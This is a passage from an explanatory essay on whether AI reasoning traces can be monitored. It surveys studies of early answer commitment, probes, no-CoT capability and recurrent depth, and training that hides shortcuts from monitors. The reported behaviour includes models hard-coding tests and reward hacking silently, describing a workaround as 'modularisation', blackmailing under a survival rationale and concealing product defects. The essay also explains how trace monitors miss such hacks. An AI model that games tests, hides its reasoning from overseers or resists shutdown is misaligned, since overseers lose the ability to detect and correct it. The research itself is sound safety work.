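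Other tasks show the opposite pattern. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test of two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the first written step, a model could give the correct answer to fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually solved. The answer became available gradually, as expected if the model needs the steps.

These results mean an area of 0.93 isn't suspicious in itself. It would be normal for R1 on a recall question but surprising for a small model on a multi-step sum. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how a trained model behaves on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold to match. They also warn that their method is unsuited to tasks a model can solve or guess without reasoning, such as some multiple-choice questions.

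### Early confidence and flawed arguments

An early answer might be harmless if the model then wrote a good argument for it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* by counting logical flaws in reasoning traces. They cut each trace at eleven points and classified it as prematurely or progressively confident. They then had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, check every statement in the trace against the question and the earlier statements.

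| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, progressive |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on commonsense questions and small on science and multi-step reasoning. Wrong answers don't fully explain it, because even among correctly answered commonsense questions, 12.5% of prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. This comparison used a slightly different cut-off to separate the groups.

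The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the argument. On commonsense questions, it appeared 0.23 times per trace in the prematurely confident group and 0.09 times in the other group. One would expect this if the argument can't change an answer the model has already settled on.

The classification depends on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently confidence rises along the trace but not how high it starts. It would class the invented trace with an area of 0.93 as progressive because confidence rises at every cut. The researchers also tried a score that gives weight to high early confidence. It agreed with the original grouping for more than 87% of traces, so this weakness probably doesn't undo the main result.

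Gai and colleagues then trained models with a penalty for early confidence. One of these models acknowledged misleading hints in 22.2% of its traces on competition problems, up from 15.2% with ordinary training. This suggests that committing to an answer early is one reason models leave out hints, but this model still left them out in more than three quarters of its traces.

### Can a probe read a decision?

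Forced answers show what a model would say if interrupted. Probes seem to improve on this by showing the decision without interrupting the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin studied small models that often switched to a hinted answer. They trained probes on the activations from just before the first word of reasoning, and these probes predicted whether the hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the entire trace. A good part of the outcome in these models was apparently predictable from how they had processed the prompt.

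The same seems to hold for actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the direction for that decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. This resembles Anthropic's desperation experiment, where researchers also changed a choice from inside the model and the text adapted to it.

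But a probe that predicts an answer may not have found a decision, because just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this difference on puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, when the text had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the candidate the model was about to mention was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the model's final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

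In that test, a probe decoded the next name but almost nothing about the eventual choice. A naive experiment could have made this look like a decision whenever the next name was also the final answer.

Han and colleagues also report the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on, probes picked up the final answer much more strongly than the next mention. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. The MMLU result supports the finding that answers are often settled early on that benchmark. For a new task, though, researchers would need to run this kind of control before treating a successful probe as proof that the model has committed to an answer.

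### Settled in advance or nudged along the way

*Post-hoc reasoning* is a common name for a trace written after the model's answer is already determined. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that many traces influenced by hints don't fit this description. They used resampling, which means letting the model continue a trace many times from different points. Du and colleagues also used this method, to measure the importance of each step.

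Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had followed a professor's incorrect hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint and gave the model only the first sentence of each trace, sampling 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Zaman and Srivastava also removed the hint, but they gave whole traces of this kind back to the model.

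The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as it received more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. In their full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

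This seems to conflict with the high early confidence that Zhang and colleagues found in shortcut traces, but they left the hint in the prompt when they forced an early answer, so the model could copy it. High confidence there shows that an answer was available, and the model might still have weighed it against other evidence if it had been allowed to continue. When the hint is removed, it can affect the answer only through the reasoning already written, so its effect builds up slowly. The same trace could therefore produce a steep curve in one experiment and a gradual one in the other.

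Nudged reasoning can be harder for a reader to detect than a fixed answer, which may leave a visible disagreement between the argument and the conclusion, as in the algebra problem with the answer 15. A nudged trace may contain no such disagreement and no clearly false sentence, because the bias lies in what the model recalled and what it didn't go back to check.

### An early answer is not a motive

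None of these methods measures *why* a model settled early. A model that recognises a familiar problem and a model that has found a leaked answer can produce the same curve. In the date example, an agent that knew from the start how to write a general parser would be just as confident as one that immediately decided to return the expected value. The counterfactual test can distinguish them, because removing the visible test would change the second agent's code but leave the first agent's mostly unchanged.

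A motive stated in a trace may not have driven the model's choice. Macar and colleagues examined four reasoning models in a blackmail scenario much like Anthropic's. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers resampled from each such sentence until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace, since a model may otherwise repeat it a few lines later. This took about one to four attempts, and removing the idea barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect on the choice. An alarming sentence could therefore mislead a reader, as a calm one could, although this kind of test can't exclude a motive that never appears in the text.

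A gradual rise in confidence doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In Anthropic's list-summing task, Claude found its shortcut only after several honest attempts had failed. Its final answer could hardly have been available at the beginning, so a method that looks for early confidence might well have missed the shortcut. The published tests mostly cover a different situation, in which researchers planted a loophole, the prompt or the training made it easy to use, and a model with a few billion parameters gave a short answer that a program could check. Even the "code" questions in the entropy experiments asked models to work out what short programs do, not to write software. When a coding agent works for hours and discovers a flaw in its tests near the end, there is no single answer that researchers could force it to give 25% of the way through.

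## When does a model need to write its reasoning down?

A coding agent that discovers a flaw in its tests only after hours of work can't have known the shortcut when it started. It had to carry intermediate results from one step to the next, and a language model does much of that in text. If a model can't do a task without writing out steps, a reader should be able to find those steps somewhere. This is less helpful for detecting shortcuts when the shortcut is easy or when the model can do more without writing anything. How much models can do without writing rose sharply in 2026.

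### Why hard tasks force steps into the text

Some work can happen all at once, such as multiplying ten separate pairs of numbers. Other work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. For example, if A points to F, F points to C and C points to K, finding where A leads requires following the links one by one.

The layers limit how many serial steps a model can do in one round, however much it does in parallel. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but that information only moves up through the layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. With L layers and k written tokens before the answer, and counting each layer as one step, the longest possible series of dependent steps is

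L × (k + 1)

A 100-layer model could do 100 steps in a row without writing anything down, but for a 1,000-step task it would need to write at least nine tokens along the way. In practice it would need many more, because one token can hold only a small intermediate result.

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and other researchers at Google DeepMind use this limit to argue for monitoring. They distinguish a trace that does part of the computation from one that rationalises an answer the model could have produced anyway. When they repeated earlier experiments but made the misbehaviour harder to carry out, the models exposed their reasoning.

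OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more recent test of Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released when it came out in September. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told the model to work on them covertly during an unrelated software task. A monitor that could see both the trace and the actions detected the mathematics every time, so the model couldn't do the work without leaving signs of it. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than spotting misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

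A long trace doesn't prove that the model needed what it wrote. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 test in which independent researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of competition mathematics questions and made Astra answer immediately. Its score rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1%, although the numbers had nothing to do with the problems. Filler gives a model more room for parallel work without adding serial steps, so some of a long trace's benefit may come from its length rather than its content. On one reasoning benchmark, however, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points.

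### Which shortcuts need written steps

To write the date function, an agent only has to notice that there is one test and copy the expected value. That takes hardly any serial computation, so the necessity argument gives no reason to expect the decision to appear in the trace. The same is true of a model that copies a professor's answer from the prompt.

Anthropic's list-summing task is a harder case because Claude had to find a pattern in the test lists and a formula that relied on it. A model might well need to write some of this down, so a reader would probably find a sentence about the pattern. But the computation requires only the pattern and the formula, so the model doesn't have to write why it chose to rely on the pattern instead of reporting that the time limit was impossible. In the steered runs, part of the reason was a change to the activations, which would not have appeared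 in the working needed for the task.

More elaborate exploits should leave more evidence in the chain of thought. If an agent has to work out how a grading program runs across several files and then plan a way around it, the written plan shows what the agent is trying to do, even if the agent never states a motive.

An agent could also work through the steps in its actions. It can run a small program, read the output and use it to choose its next action, so the intermediate results pass through tool calls and the trace stays short. OpenAI's tests of what Astra could do without reasoning included tasks that required an immediate number, so the model could not write its working anywhere else. In an ordinary coding run, a reviewer needs to read the commands and files as well as the trace.

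OpenAI also compared Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without asking either model to hide anything. OpenAI scored each monitor by multiplying the share of cases it correctly flagged by the share it correctly cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the traces were longer.

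The gap remained in longer traces on a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than Sol's. On coding tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, the gap closed in longer traces but remained in short ones. Astra's traces showed the workaround but often described it as normal code modularisation, whereas Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the difference on short coding traces to how the monitor classified borderline cases, and says the mild euphemism isn't necessarily deliberate.

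### Measuring what a model can do without writing

No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can do without writing any intermediate reasoning. Researchers usually express it as a 50% time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each would take a person, and make the model answer at once. Then they fit a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person time t, b is how steeply that chance falls as problems get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance is 50%. A 30-minute horizon refers to a person's working time, not to how long the model thinks.

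It also doesn't mean that the model is reliable on half-hour problems. One of the fits in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* has an h of 18.7 minutes and a b of 0.554. On that curve, the success rate is 80% or higher only for problems that take a person about a minute and a half or less.

These are the main estimates:

| Source of estimate | Model | Tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
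| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* | GPT-5.5 | 32 benchmarks of many kinds | 3.0 minutes |
| AISI, in OpenAI's system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes |
| AISI, in OpenAI's system card | GPT-6 Astra | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes |
| AISI, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics | About 40 minutes |
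| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* | GPT-6 Astra | 37 benchmarks of many kinds | 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15–40 minutes |

The first row comes from *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, a December 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition, would need for each problem, rather than timing people. He found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would have reached about 7 minutes by the time OpenAI released Astra.

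*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, repeats AISI's December figure and adds that no model the institute had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. AISI's two sets of figures put Astra at roughly seven to nine times the earlier models, so they agree better on the size of the jump than on the horizon. AISI had warned in September that its estimate might be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that support monitoring are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

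The independent estimate has a wide range because the tests were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. When a model solves nearly every short problem and there are few long ones, the data give little information about the problem length at which success falls to 50%. The first fit, on the 31 short-answer benchmarks, gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit.

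The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave 9.2 minutes instead. A commenter objected that the imaginary scores weren't evidence. The reply was that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so a zero on tasks that take days is a reasonable guess. It probably is, but the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on how many imaginary benchmarks were added and how long their problems were.

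Astra's gains also varied widely between tasks, which a single horizon doesn't show. Without a trace, Astra scored 100% on following chains of links, up from 63% for GPT-5.5, and 98% on a software benchmark called test case prediction, up from 54%. On sudoku it scored only 31%, up from 25%. The median across the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable horizon of their own was 2 to 3 minutes, with no apparent progress since GPT-5.5, but this median excludes the benchmarks on which Astra was almost perfect.

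These estimates don't cover finding loopholes in software tests, so applying them to shortcuts takes some guesswork. A person can see in seconds that returning the expected date will pass the test, and the models of early 2026 could probably have seen it without writing any reasoning down. Spotting the pattern in the list-summing tests might take a person several minutes, which is about the new limit on what models can do without written reasoning. Astra might therefore not need to mention the pattern in its trace, though an older model would have. An exploit that takes a skilled person a day still seems far beyond what a model could find without written steps or tool calls.

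### Recurrent depth

The limit of L × (k + 1) depends on how many layers the text passes through in each round. Recurrent depth is a way to raise that number without adding layers. Sify, a technology news site, describes the technique as passing the model's internal representations through the same blocks several times, reusing the same weights. If a model uses A layers once and a block of B layers R times, its depth is

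A + R × B

A model might have 20 ordinary layers and a block of 40 layers that it runs three times. It stores only 60 layers but has a depth of 140. It writes no tokens between the repeats, so it can do more of a calculation before the next token, and the results of those extra steps don't have to appear in its chain of thought.

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim that this technique was recurrent depth to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does internally in a form people can't reliably read. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might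 be the worst development for AI safety so far.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI's documents don't settle whether it does. The system card's chapter on monitorability mentions "architectural changes" only to say they probably aren't why Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace.

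If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down the steps of a long serial task. A model with twice the depth can do twice as many steps per token, but it still needs many tokens for a long task. This fits the test in which the model couldn't keep long mathematics out of its visible reasoning.

A modest increase in depth could go with a horizon nearly nine times as long as Sol's, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, and because horizons are very sensitive to accuracy. On the curve with a b of 0.554, a tenfold longer horizon corresponds to raising the chance of success on a given problem from 50% to about 78%. Better training could account for much of that improvement without recurrence. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also questions whether looping explains the changes in Astra's traces, and Sify reports that he considers the connection much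 weaker than some headlines suggest.

### What training and data contribute

OpenAI studied these causes more broadly in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026), which covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models had written. The study used no-CoT capability and controllability as stand-ins for monitorability. Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the trace itself, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase.

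No-CoT capability improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4. One plausible reason for the link is that people often write a result without the working. To predict the result, the model has to do some of the working internally.

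In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT ability improve together, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their models. draganover writes that improvements in perplexity "consistently lead to" more no-CoT ability, but a correlation can't support that causal claim, since newer models differ in many other ways too. If the link is causal, though, it matters more than recurrent depth, because developers can decide against a looped architecture, but pretraining consists of making the model better at predicting text.

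Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI found that further training after pretraining reduced controllability, and judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring for the time being. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them.

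Controllability matters because a model that has to write a step down in order to use it may still be able to choose the words. Those words can matter a lot to a monitor, as they did when Astra called its workaround "modularisation". AISI also found that Astra's traces were more compressed than those of earlier models and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear, although people could generally follow them.

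Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can answer without a trace may still write a full and accurate one, and a model that can control its wording when asked may never do so unasked. But they take the two measures together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. Direct tests of monitors on Astra also supported this conclusion.

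Length still limits both abilities. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

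## Can training make reasoning look cleaner without improving behaviour?

A model can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts in its trace without being told to, if training gives lower rewards to traces that mention them. A developer might penalise a model for writing "I will just return the expected value" to discourage hard-coding, but the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the sentence and keeping the hard-coded answer.

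### How a penalty on words rewards silence

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its code passes the visible tests and loses 0.7 points if a grader finds a shortcut mentioned in the trace. The task is hard, so honest attempts pass only 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes. These invented numbers give the following average rewards:

| What the agent does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
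|---|---|---|
| Attempts a general solution | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent gains nothing by staying silent if there is no penalty. With the penalty in place, the silent shortcut earns 0.6 points more than honest work, and a larger penalty would lower only the score in the middle row.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. A common method samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes four attempts, which are an honest failure (0), an honest success (1), an open shortcut (0.3) and a silent shortcut (1). The average is 0.575, so training reinforces the honest success and the silent shortcut equally. But the model can repeat the honest success only as often as it can solve the problem,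 while the shortcut is always available.

Checking the code can change this. If held-out tests catch a shortcut with probability c, and getting caught costs K points, honest work with a pass rate of p pays better when

p > 1 − cK

With p = 0.4 and K = 1, the tests must catch more than 60% of shortcuts. The content of the agent's trace does not affect this condition.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first major demonstration that training can hide bad behaviour in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that training a model directly against a monitor of its trace can teach it to keep the bad behaviour while making it harder to read.

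Less direct pressure can have similar effects. Anwar and colleagues cite research in which grading only a model's outputs led it to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks it wasn't trained on. Rewarding short traces can also remove information that a monitor needs, even though nobody intended to hide it.

### Google's accidental experiment

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model's training.

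The three main figures measure different things:

| Change during training | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared, relative to the start |
| Up 26% | Features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking, relative to the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Reward hacks that the trace didn't mention, as a share of all reward hacks |

The share of hacks that the model disclosed fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of about 28%. The 61% doesn't mean that the model used 61% fewer hacks or disclosed 61% fewer of them.

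If the model had hacked 100 times at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly, and hacking had risen in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 hacks at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Much of the 61% drop would have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer traces that discussed hacking without doing it, or fewer of these words per hack. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the solutions became more suspicious.

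In a comparable run after Google stopped the reasoning from being visible in this way, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure on the trace caused the drop in mentions, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Even at the end of the affected run, the traces still disclosed nearly two thirds of the hacks, so they remained useful to a monitor. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

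Accidental grading doesn't always do this much damage. OpenAI also discovered that it had graded some models' chains of thought by mistake, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts that conclusion, saying the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The reward table suggests one reason such accidents could differ. If a grader sees the trace but rarely lowers the score because of it, the model gains very little reward by leaving the shortcut out of the trace.

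### Could training a model to sound calm teach it to mask?

Anthropic raised a similar concern about emotional language when it published its experiment on desperation. It warned that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. It called this "a form of learned deception" that could spread to other behaviour, and argued that systems are safer when they show these states than when they learn to conceal them.

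Anthropic's post doesn't include a test of this warning. Its calm traces came from steering a model, not from training one to sound calm. Google's run is related evidence, because words disappeared from the traces while the behaviour they described continued. But those words were about hacking, and the published figures don't cover emotion representations.

Another result in the post shows that training can change the representations themselves. Post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made vectors for intense emotions such as "exasperated" and "enthusiastic" less active, and vectors such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active. A calmer style could therefore reflect a real internal change. But this was Claude's general training, so we can't tell from it what a penalty on emotional words would do.

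Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks and penalising only one for emotional language. They could then give both copies impossible tasks and measure the "desperate" vector after each failed attempt, along with the rate of cheating. If the penalised copy wrote calmly but its vector still rose and it still cheated as often, the warning would be right. If the vector and the cheating both fell, the penalty would have changed more than the model's writing style.

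Anthropic suggests addressing the cause instead. Developers could teach models not to associate failed software tests with desperation, or add examples of people staying resilient under pressure to the pretraining data. If this worked, it would probably make traces calmer too, so a user couldn't tell from a trace's calm tone whether the developer had changed how the model responds to failure or only how it writes about it.

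### Controlling a trace on request

The models in these cases changed their habits over many training updates. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) instead examined whether a model can change its trace when asked. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing existing test problems with an instruction about the trace. For example, a model might have to solve a science question while adding a given word to every sentence of its reasoning.

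Across 13 reasoning models, the share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised them, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

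Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. GPT-6 Astra had far more control six months later, but it may not be the most controllable model. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the benchmark existed, still scored higher than all the models current in October.

Models' low control over their reasoning was reassuring about the risk that they might deliberately rewrite it when they know someone is watching, but it offers little protection against a penalty in training. A model that can't avoid a word on request can still learn to stop using it over thousands of training updates that penalise the word. OpenAI names direct optimisation pressure as another way monitorability could decline, and repeats its commitment not to apply such pressure to its most advanced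 reasoning models. The company has a lot at stake, since Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough.

### Training the answer to go through the trace

Avoiding pressure on traces doesn't make them informative, so some researchers have tried to train models to put more of what matters into the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, from May 2026, does this without changing the reward or grading the trace.

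In ordinary training, the computations for every token the model writes help to determine how its weights change. A model can therefore learn to copy expected outputs from the prompt directly into its code, with the trace playing no part. The most consistent of the four methods in the study, CoT Gradient, lets only the tokens of the trace change the weights directly. For a layer that multiplies its input X by weights W and adds b, the calculation becomes

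Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

Here m is 1 for tokens in the trace and 0 for all others, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and sg means that training treats W as fixed. The output Y is the same as usual, but the tokens of the final answer no longer directly affect the updates to W. The model then has to improve its score mostly through what it computes and writes in the trace.

The researchers tried this on small Gemma models, which had to repair faulty programs and earned reward for passing the visible tests. One program was supposed to check whether a small grid of symbols appears inside a larger one. The prompt included eight tests and a hint not to hard-code them. After training, the models still used a lookup table with an answer for each of the eight inputs.

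After ordinary training, the model's trace for this problem listed generic edge cases and described sliding a window across the larger grid to compare the contents. It contained no mention of the test inputs or hint of a lookup table. After CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, the table appeared in the trace before it appeared in the answer.

The pattern held across the dataset. With every method, the pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at around 32% on hidden tests. Ordinary training produced traces that almost never revealed the lookup tables. CoT Gradient did not make the model less likely to take the shortcut, but a language-model judge found that the traces disclosed it in nearly all of the hacked solutions.

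The disclosure was also less frank than those results might suggest. In one of the traces with a table, the model correctly diagnosed two bugs in the program, introduced "a corrected version", and then wrote out the stored answers. A careful reader would notice that the code doesn't fix the bugs, but the model had falsely described it as corrected. The main measure counted a shortcut as disclosed if lookup code appeared in the trace, so a model could satisfy it by drafting its final code there. Someone who could read the submitted program would see the same table without the trace.

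A second experiment showed that the effect can transfer to shortcuts that weren't available in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to new problems. CoT Gradient and ordinary training led to similar accuracy without hints, and the model followed wrong hints at similar rates after either method. But as ordinary training went on, the traces showed less often that the model had followed a hint. With CoT Gradient, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the traces where the model followed the hint.

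The largest model in the study had 12 billion parameters, and two of the four methods need too much memory for long texts. On simple arithmetic with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, CoT Gradient made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong, so in that one case it partly prevented the shortcut rather than only getting the model to disclose it.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

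Anwar and colleagues do reward the trace itself, but for being informative about the output instead of for avoiding certain content. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z(1), …, z(n), each followed by an output o(1), …, o(n). The reward for pair i is

r(i) = (1/|o(i)|) × [ln π(o(i) | x, z(i)) − ln((1/n) Σ π(o(i) | x, z(k)))]

where π is the probability the model gives to an output after a particular trace, the sum runs over all n traces, and |o(i)| is the output's length. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others.

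Suppose the model writes four traces for the date task, and one of them leads to the hard-coded function. If that code has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275, and the bracketed term is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the code has a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the term is ln(0.8/0.8), or 0. A bland trace that could lead to a general parser as easily as to a hard-coded date therefore scores at or near zero, however composed it looks.

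A model could cheat on this reward too, by inventing a private code in which some harmless phrase means "hard-code the tests". To discourage this, the researchers limit how much the trained model's outputs after a given trace can differ from the original model's outputs after the same trace. They also focus training on the least informative traces, because otherwise the model could raise the average by making already clear traces clearer.

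Their coding test started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had deliberately trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. They count a solution as a hack if it games the visible tests and fails the held-out ones. The monitor read only the trace:

| Training | Average trace length, in tokens | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
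| Starting model | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer traces only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informative traces, no limit on outputs | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The monitor missed about 85 hacks per 100 solutions from the starting model and about 17 after the full method. Most of this improvement came from the model hacking less often. If the model had hacked as often as before, a monitor that caught 37.4% of hacks would still have missed about 54 per 100 solutions.

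Rewarding length alone produced traces of about the same size but barely helped the monitor, so the full method's benefit doesn't seem to come simply from giving the monitor more text to read. Without the limit on outputs (last row), the monitor caught more hacks but raised five times as many false alarms as with the full method, and more than two thirds of the solutions were neither hacks nor correct.

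Anwar and colleagues found that a reward for informative text made a model hack less. They distinguish "revelation", in which the model does the same thing but says so, from "replacement", in which it writes a different trace and takes a different action. The starting model often described a general solution and then hard-coded the tests. When the researchers swapped traces between the starting and trained models, most of the gain came from new traces that the starting model would also have followed with correct code. The starting model could already behave better, and training made it write the traces that led it to do so.

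A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and to hide its reasoning about doing so. With the full method, it denied a defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%. A monitor reading the traces caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%, although the traces did not get longer. Rewarding length alone made this model refuse to answer about two thirds of the time.

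Informative traces also tend to be longer. Anwar and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered a judge's ratings of how complete and readable its traces were. On science questions, their method recovered 56.3% of that loss while giving up about a fifth of the reduction in length. After accounting for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its trace, so the training didn't seem to make deliberate concealment easier. They haven't established whether the gains would persist after further training or under determined attempts to evade a monitor.

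These results suggest that a blanket rule against training on traces is too simple. Penalising a trace for mentioning a shortcut gives the model more incentive to leave it out, while rewarding a trace for predicting the output gives it less. But the strongest gains came from models that the researchers had first deliberately damaged. It is less clear how much a leading model with ordinary training would benefit, or how well the method would work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

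### Would the training reveal an unstated driver?

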